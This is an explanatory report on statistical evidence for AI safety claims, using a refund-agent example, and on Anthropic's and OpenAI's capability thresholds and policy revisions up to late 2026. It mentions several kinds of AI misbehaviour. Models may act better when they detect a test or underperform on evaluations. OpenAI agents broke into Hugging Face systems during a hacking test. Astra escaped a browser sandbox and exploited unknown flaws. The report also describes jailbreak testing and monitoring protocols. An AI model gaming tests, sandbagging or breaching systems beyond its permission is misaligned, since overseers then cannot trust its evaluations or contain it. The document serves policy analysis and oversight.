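This is more demanding than the rule of three, as the refund shop shows. Suppose its managers think rates of 1 in 1,000 and 0.5 in 1,000 are equally likely and rule out all others. After 3,000 clean cases, the odds of the higher rate fall to 0.22 of their starting value, leaving an 18% chance that the agent's rate is at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The managers therefore can't be 95% sure that the rate is below the ceiling, even though the 95% confidence bound is met.

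Kaur also reports the chance of false certification, which is the chance that a system with harm rate *p* passes without a single failure. This is simpler because it doesn't involve *r* or τ, and it is the rule of three again. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance below 5%, and seven of the eight benchmark suites in Kaur's review are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites has 2,100.

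The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so testing eventually becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. With *r* and τ both at 0.5, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe if the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. A tenfold reduction in the odds is impossible for harms rarer than about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget.

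By the same method, one harmful answer in a test of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than none if the suspected rate is 1 in 1,000, but weaker evidence if the suspected rate is 1%. At 1%, an unsafe system would produce about five harmful answers, so a single one even counts in the system's favour, cutting the odds that it is unsafe to about a seventh of what they were. A registration should therefore specify how each possible number of harmful answers will be interpreted, including those between zero and a clear failure.

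Kaur wants developers to preregister the harms they test for, the rates they can detect, how they choose test cases and how they will decide. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and goes back to a 1983 medical article on the rule of three. A developer can use it to work out what a test could prove before running it, and make the test bigger if necessary.

### Shared causes, new customers and fraudsters

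All of these formulas assume independent cases drawn from the same population that the agent will serve. Refund requests are not like that.

*Shared causes* make a clean record look more reassuring than it is. If the agent misreads the rule on opened headphones, it may get every such request wrong, and a month with few headphones returned will hide the fault. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect,

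1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of cases in a group and ρ (rho) measures how closely outcomes within a group go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the shop's 6,000 cases are worth about 1,765 independent ones. Even without a single wrongful payment, the bound would be 1.7 in 1,000, well above the ceiling. Kaur cautions that this correction is an approximation, but the direction is certain.

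The shop also can't measure ρ from a clean record. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had the same problem. It pooled three trials of fluoride varnish in young children and found no adverse events related to the trials, so it calculated the upper bound three times, assuming correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The shop could do the same, but should register beforehand which of the three bounds has to pass.

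Even deciding what to count as a case can be difficult. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

*Changes in users* can raise or lower the true rate. January customers returning Christmas presents may be harder or easier for the agent to handle than the October customers in the trial. The shop randomly split real requests, so it avoids the worst version of this problem, which affects tests built from invented prompts. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. If nobody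 knows how the test cases relate to real use, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in real use. A benchmark full of deliberate attacks may also overstate the harm in ordinary traffic.

*Adapting attackers* push the true rate above the estimate. During the first month, few people know that an AI agent handles refunds. Once somebody finds wording that gets money out of it and posts it online, wrongful payments will multiply, and they will all share a cause. A model that behaves better when it detects a test also makes the estimate too low.

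Testing more ordinary cases would not help much against attackers, but a skilled attack before launch might. In Kaur's illustration, a team of testers would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attempt by such a team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are invented. To get real ones, the shop would have to have the testers attack an agent it knows to be unsafe and one it knows to be acceptable. The whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many messages the testers send, because each message builds on the last.

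### Checking the results during a rollout

Few deployers wait a month before looking at the results. In a staged rollout, the agent might handle 5% of requests at first, then 25%, then 50%, with a check before each increase. Doctors have the same reason to look early. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, points out that patients may otherwise keep receiving a treatment that the data could already have shown to be inferior.

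Stopping at the first favorable result makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the agent has no effect on staff time and a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests after each fifth of the data and stops as soon as a result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is nearly 20%, as the statistician Klim McPherson showed in a 1974 note. The 14% is lower than the 23% for five unrelated measures because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

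Extending a failed trial raises the chance of wrongly passing a safety test in the same way. Suppose an agent's true rate of wrongful payments is exactly 0.8 in 1,000, so it should fail. If the shop checks once, after 3,750 cases, the agent has a 5% chance of passing with no wrongful payments. If it fails and the shop extends the trial to 5,925 cases, allowing one wrongful payment, the total chance of passing rises to 7.6%. Extending the trial again to 7,875 cases, allowing two, raises the total to 9.4%. Each check comes from the table above and is valid on its own.

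McPherson's remedy was a stricter test at every look. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), he also insisted that the trial's protocol state the number and timing of the looks. Many medical trials now use a later correction, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is very strict early and relaxes towards the end. With five equally spaced looks, the first requires a p-value of about 0.0005% and the last about 4.1%. An early result must therefore be overwhelming to stop the trial, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as if nobody had looked earlier. A variant by Lan and DeMets lets researchers choose when to look as the trial proceeds, provided they fix in advance a rule for how much of the 5% they use up by each point.

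Other methods remain valid whenever the shop decides to stop. One works like a bet that the agent is safe. The shop registers its ceiling, 0.001, and a lower rate it hopes the agent will achieve, say 0.0002. It starts with an imaginary stake of €1, which it multiplies by (1 − 0.0002)/(1 − 0.001), or about 1.0008, after each clean case and by 0.0002/0.001, or one fifth, after each wrongful payment. If the agent's true rate is at or above the ceiling, the stake does not grow on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, its chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20.

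The shop can therefore check the results after every request and declare the ceiling met once the stake reaches €20. This takes about 3,740 clean cases, compared with 3,000 for a single planned check, and each wrongful payment adds roughly 2,010 cases. The extra testing seems worthwhile for a deployer that knows its managers will look at the results every day anyway.

The shop's existing stopping rule needs no such correction. A count of wrongful payments can only go up, so checking it daily reveals the seventh sooner without making it more likely. But the rule is fairly lenient. An agent exactly at the ceiling would reach seven wrongful payments in a month about 39% of the time, and one at twice the ceiling would do so about 95% of the time.

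### Who should choose the tolerable rate

This arithmetic can't establish whether 1 in 1,000 is a good ceiling. Kaur derives τ from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a launch unnecessarily. If deploying an unsafe system is a hundred times worse, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ is 0.01, and a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 9,204 clean trials. But a company that wants to launch has an incentive to underestimate the harm from an unsafe system and overestimate the harm from a delay.

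*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme in which a public authority, rather than the developer, sets an acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the range of inputs over which it applies. Statistical software then samples the system's behaviour and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ, and it needs a new one after a material update or a change of use. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, since setting one also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility.

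This would stop a company from registering a threshold it already expects to pass. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. They argue that fixed limits help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but warn that limits also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Whoever sets δ should therefore monitor the measurement too. An authority is unlikely to set a rate for refund errors, but the shop's payment processor or insurer could.

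Levy and Perl's method covers a system's own errors but not deliberate attacks, which are a large part of the danger for a refund agent. It also relies on a statistical assumption that often fails for language models, which most agents are built on. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a car's emergency braking system but report no test of a real one.

The example also uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing directly that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A million cars, each driving for an hour a day, would need more than eight years, and the manufacturer would surely have changed the software by then. The inequality that Levy and Perl use for their bound requires far more testing, about 2 billion billion samples at 99% confidence, even if none of them shows a failure.

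Scholz explains that aviation engineers support such numbers by combining larger risks that they can verify and by building in redundancy, such as a second engine, rather than by counting failures. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 30,000 uses, a rate that about 90,000 trials of each without a failure could support. If they fail independently, both will fail together about once in 900 million uses. That independence is hard to defend for AI agents, because a second copy of the same model, set to check the first, may well fail on the same deceptive input.

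A registered failure rate for rare catastrophes may be impossible to test, even if it is precise, public and set by an impartial authority. Kaur concludes that developers should say so openly and rely on other kinds of evidence. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further, proposing that developers be required to publish the assumptions behind their safety tests, such as the assumption that a model that fails a practice task could not manage the real one. Outside experts would review these assumptions, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their rule might halt a lot of development.

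Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise: use a tolerable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, and have companies base most decisions on those thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, that triggers extra precautions. Companies can test for an ability much more easily than count catastrophes. They still need a margin for abilities that their tests miss or that appear between tests. Anthropic's scaling buffer is meant to provide that margin.

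## Anthropic's capability thresholds and their revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first AI company to say publicly which dangerous model abilities would require it to add safeguards, and what it would do if it could not add them in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

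Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. It usually announced the changes, but several of them weakened a commitment at about the time that commitment was becoming hard to meet.

### The if-then commitments of 2023

If a model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. In a later post on the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the standard for its models at the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones.

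Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model under ASL-2 if the model's abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check whether the model needed further safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not do this.

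The refund shop's stopping rule has the same structure, but the shop only has to count wrongful payments, while Anthropic has to judge what a model can do. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has passed, and can rewrite the policy.

The commitment to pause had an exception in the 2023 text, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

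### The first-year review and the sixfold buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic published version 2.0 along with a list of ways in which it had not fully followed version 1.0. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy with tasks it considered better. Some tests also omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This omission matters more than the three-day delay, because a model that performs below its ability looks safer than it is.

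The most serious admission concerned the safety margin. Anthropic uses a measure called effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. The 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also called for a scaling buffer, meaning that tests should give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The next test, at four times as much, would then come before that point with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

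Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this sixfold buffer. It conceded that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale. The sixfold figure was precise, but nobody could check it, and the same is true of a registered rate of one catastrophe in a billion hours.

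Anthropic disclosed each of these deviations and said why it thought the risk was low, which is more than most of the medical and psychological researchers did. But it also relaxed the rules by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. Rushed tests may be worse than late ones, as Anthropic argued, but a three-day delay hardly requires doubling the interval.

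### Changes just before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote, which listed the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, so Anthropic no longer had to show that its security could prevent a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

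Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. The company called the revision minor and referred readers to the changelog. Anthropic had been building its ASL-3 safeguards since at least October 2024, so by May it presumably knew what they could withstand. Readers can see the revision but have to guess whether that knowledge prompted it, as they would if a clinical trial team narrowed its registered main outcome a week before reporting results.

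The release is evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company says it put the safeguards in place as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait. It built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections in every later version of the policy.

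Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to ensure that each standard would exist before anyone needed it. They say Anthropic reached ASL-3 in May 2025 without having said what ASL-4 required. Williams and Freund, who are fairly sympathetic to Anthropic, agree that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

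Anthropic can answer that it had defined part of the next level. Two months before it released Claude Opus 4, version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed capabilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, including being able to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. Anthropic says it intentionally left the safeguards for ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it is hard to specify protections for models several generations away. It hoped to add the details later.

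The critics are therefore right about the safeguards, but Anthropic has a fair case on the triggers. A shop that did the same would register the seventh wrongful payment as its limit without saying what happens when the agent reaches it.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

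Anthropic said this threshold was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a new one: a model able to "compress" two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This had been Anthropic's working definition of AI R&D-5, the next threshold up. Version 3.0 also removed the duty to write an affirmative case, although Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

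Of all the revisions, this one looks most like moving a standard as a model approaches it. The February statement probably did not cause the change, since a comprehensive new policy takes more than two weeks to write. However, Anthropic had already reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5, so the people drafting version 3.0 must have known that the old threshold was close. The sabotage report makes the change less troubling because it covered similar material to an affirmative case, but Anthropic had promised it separately and could stop producing such reports without breaking the policy.

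### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the promise to pause. Anthropic had previously presented security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing model weights as its own future commitment, but version 3.0 makes it a recommendation for the industry.

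Anthropic gives several reasons. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

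It also says that governments have moved slowly and now put more weight on competitiveness and growth. A single company may be unable to provide some of the stronger safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, says that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. If Anthropic paused while its rivals continued, less careful companies could take the lead.

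The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weak reason for dropping the pause. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous needs a rule for whether to treat it as dangerous, and Anthropic already had one in its precautionary approach. Competition is a better reason, because it affects both the downsides and the benefits of a pause. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, as the exceptions in the policy show.

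Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. The refund shop's manager would have the same incentive. Possible remedies include making the consequence milder, as Anthropic did, or letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

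#### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that retains promises it won't honor. They also approve of the new requirement that Anthropic make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when these are more effective and cost about the same.

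They still worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken them without adding anything in return. They also worry that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let its pause commitment seem firmer than it was, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If the real problem is that no company can slow down alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

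They make a persuasive case for honesty, but in doing so they concede the critics' main point that the 2023 commitment would probably not have held once it became hard to keep.

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new text. Later in the year, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, objected to the treatment of cyber risks. He understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

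### Public goals and outside reviews

Anthropic has replaced the pause with a published list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk report every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress toward them publicly.

One of Anthropic's safety goals is a good example of a criterion stated in advance. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat everything found by participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October and archived the original wording, so readers can compare the goal with the reported result, although Anthropic judged that result itself.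 Other goals were easier. One was only to launch some ambitious security projects, which Anthropic had done by 2 April.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report arguing that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which would be a better response than most of COMPare's correction letters received.

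A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its risk ratings in two of four areas, though neither went above "low". One of the increases came after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes changes to the policy since the last report, including two updated thresholds.

Anthropic controls much of what reviewers can publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they kept all their conclusions. In a larger investigation a few weeks later, METR had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses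 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster.

Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request an outside review. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust did not use this power for the August report.

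### The doubling threshold in 2026

Version 3.0 left it unclear what it would mean for AI to compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that AI would have to double the pace at which models' overall capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count.

This clarification excluded a much lower bar. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference:

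1. Capabilities improve because of better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, these must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or roughly four to nine times.
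3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. If doubled productivity had been enough, the company would have been far past the threshold by the autumn. The original wording fits the stricter reading better, so version 3.1 looks like a genuine clarification, but Anthropic made it only after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

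In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the danger more closely. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current when last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

The baseline has also changed since version 3.0, which compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the current baseline considers both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. If that faster period counts towards the baseline, doubling it is harder.

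#### From 1.97 to "met"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was not yet accelerating its progress by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as calling it "plausible" that the company exceeded this factor overall, although its central estimate was slightly lower and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

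An estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 shows why a threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty. With a safety margin like the refund shop's, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to treat the threshold as crossed in August.

On 2 November, before offering shares to the public, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had determined, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, that it met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have disclosed this in a prospectus because companies have to warn investors about risks.

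The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is sensible because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over, but expectations are harder to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts for future models, and Anthropic didn't state in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

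Meeting the threshold no longer leads to a pause. Anthropic plans to keep records of its critical development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It says it cannot commit to the more demanding industry-wide measures on its own.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.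 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he announced the delay.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) says the company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

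These steps require sacrifices, which is evidence against the view that Anthropic acts on safety only when it has little to lose. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

However, no earlier commitment required the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models. In that paragraph, he gave no measure of the standard and did not mention the threshold that Anthropic had declared met three weeks earlier. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it has now done so. If training starts in January, outsiders will have no published criterion for judging whether the security and alignment are good enough.

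In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He describes Anthropic's recent actions as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time.

### Disclosed deviations and changed standards

When an organisation discloses a deviation from a registered standard, the standard stays in place and readers can see that the organisation missed it. If the organisation changes the standard instead, it may never have to report a miss. Anthropic's revisions include both disclosed deviations and changed standards, and some are hard to classify.

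| Change | Effect on the commitment | Reason given | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late tests, substituted tasks and unmeasured buffer, reported October 2024 | Missed, then partly relaxed | Yes, for each shortfall | Disclosed deviation, followed by a looser standard |
| Exclusion of more insiders, May 2025 | Narrower, eight days before it applied | Referred to the changelog | Changed standard |
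| ASL-4 safeguards left undefined | Incomplete | Yes, in 2026 | Missed promise, explained late |
| Entry-level researcher threshold replaced, February 2026 | Higher bar and no affirmative case | Partly | Changed standard |
| Pause dropped, February 2026 | Weaker | Yes, at length | Changed standard, openly declared |
| Nuclear and radiological risks removed, February 2026 | Narrower | No | Changed standard |
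| Meaning of "doubling" settled, April 2026 | Excludes an easier trigger | Yes | Probably a clarification |
| Training delayed, November 2026 | Stricter in practice | Yes, in general terms | Voluntary action without a published criterion |

The public record is good enough to make such a table. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to 2023. The policy page links to redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for version 2.2 and each version since 3.1. It lists none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, so outsiders such as Williams and Freund had to work out for themselves what had changed.

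The record is much less useful for judging motives. To tell whether Anthropic raised a threshold because a model was about to cross it, readers would need to know what its tests showed when it was drafting the revision. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes some of this evidence for the AI research threshold, namely test results and a staff survey. But Anthropic found the judgment subjective, so the published results do not establish how close the model was. Anthropic could give readers a clearer answer without revealing secrets to competitors by giving its latest test results to an outside reviewer whenever it proposes to change a threshold. The reviewer would then say publicly whether any current model was close to the old threshold.

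## OpenAI's safety thresholds and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has had a policy like Anthropic's since December 2023. In the late summer of 2026 it placed a model at the policy's highest level for the first time, and a few weeks later it cancelled the release of another model on safety grounds. Few companies impose such a serious consequence on themselves. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a passing score before it ran the tests, so outsiders can't check the decision against one.

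### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches the High level if it would make an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Critical level is for models that could create a new kind of danger. These need safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without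 human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In 2025 OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its framework required it to halt further development of any such model until it had. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap and judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

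OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The framework does not list the scores, and the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### Who decides, and what a rival can change

A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. In the refund shop, the manager who wants the agent would pick the accountants and could ignore them, although the shop's owners could overrule the manager.

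OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

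This is better than rewriting the policy when a rival appears, because readers know beforehand what would justify a change. But being more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards is a low standard. OpenAI's public statements about Astra do not invoke the clause.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

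OpenAI was already dealing with an incident from July, in which its agents, which did not include Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the measures that followed from both events. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped any work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and much of that work had not resumed.

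The new requirements included stronger isolation for any code a model writes, and network barriers designed so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Programs inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

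That 30-minute rule is a good stopping rule. It has a time limit, and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

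### The terms of release

OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model, and launched it as GPT-6 Astra in early September. At first only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue would then widen access. OpenAI would also monitor the model while customers used it and stop actions that looked unauthorised, even though this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

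In a set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the announcement does not give the minimum refusal rate OpenAI would have accepted, so readers cannot tell whether Astra met it.

The table compares OpenAI's conduct with what it had written in 2025.

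| The 2025 framework | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and was still working on new rules on 28 September |
| Halt further development until Critical safeguards are specified | It paused work that fell short of the new requirements and let other work continue or resume |
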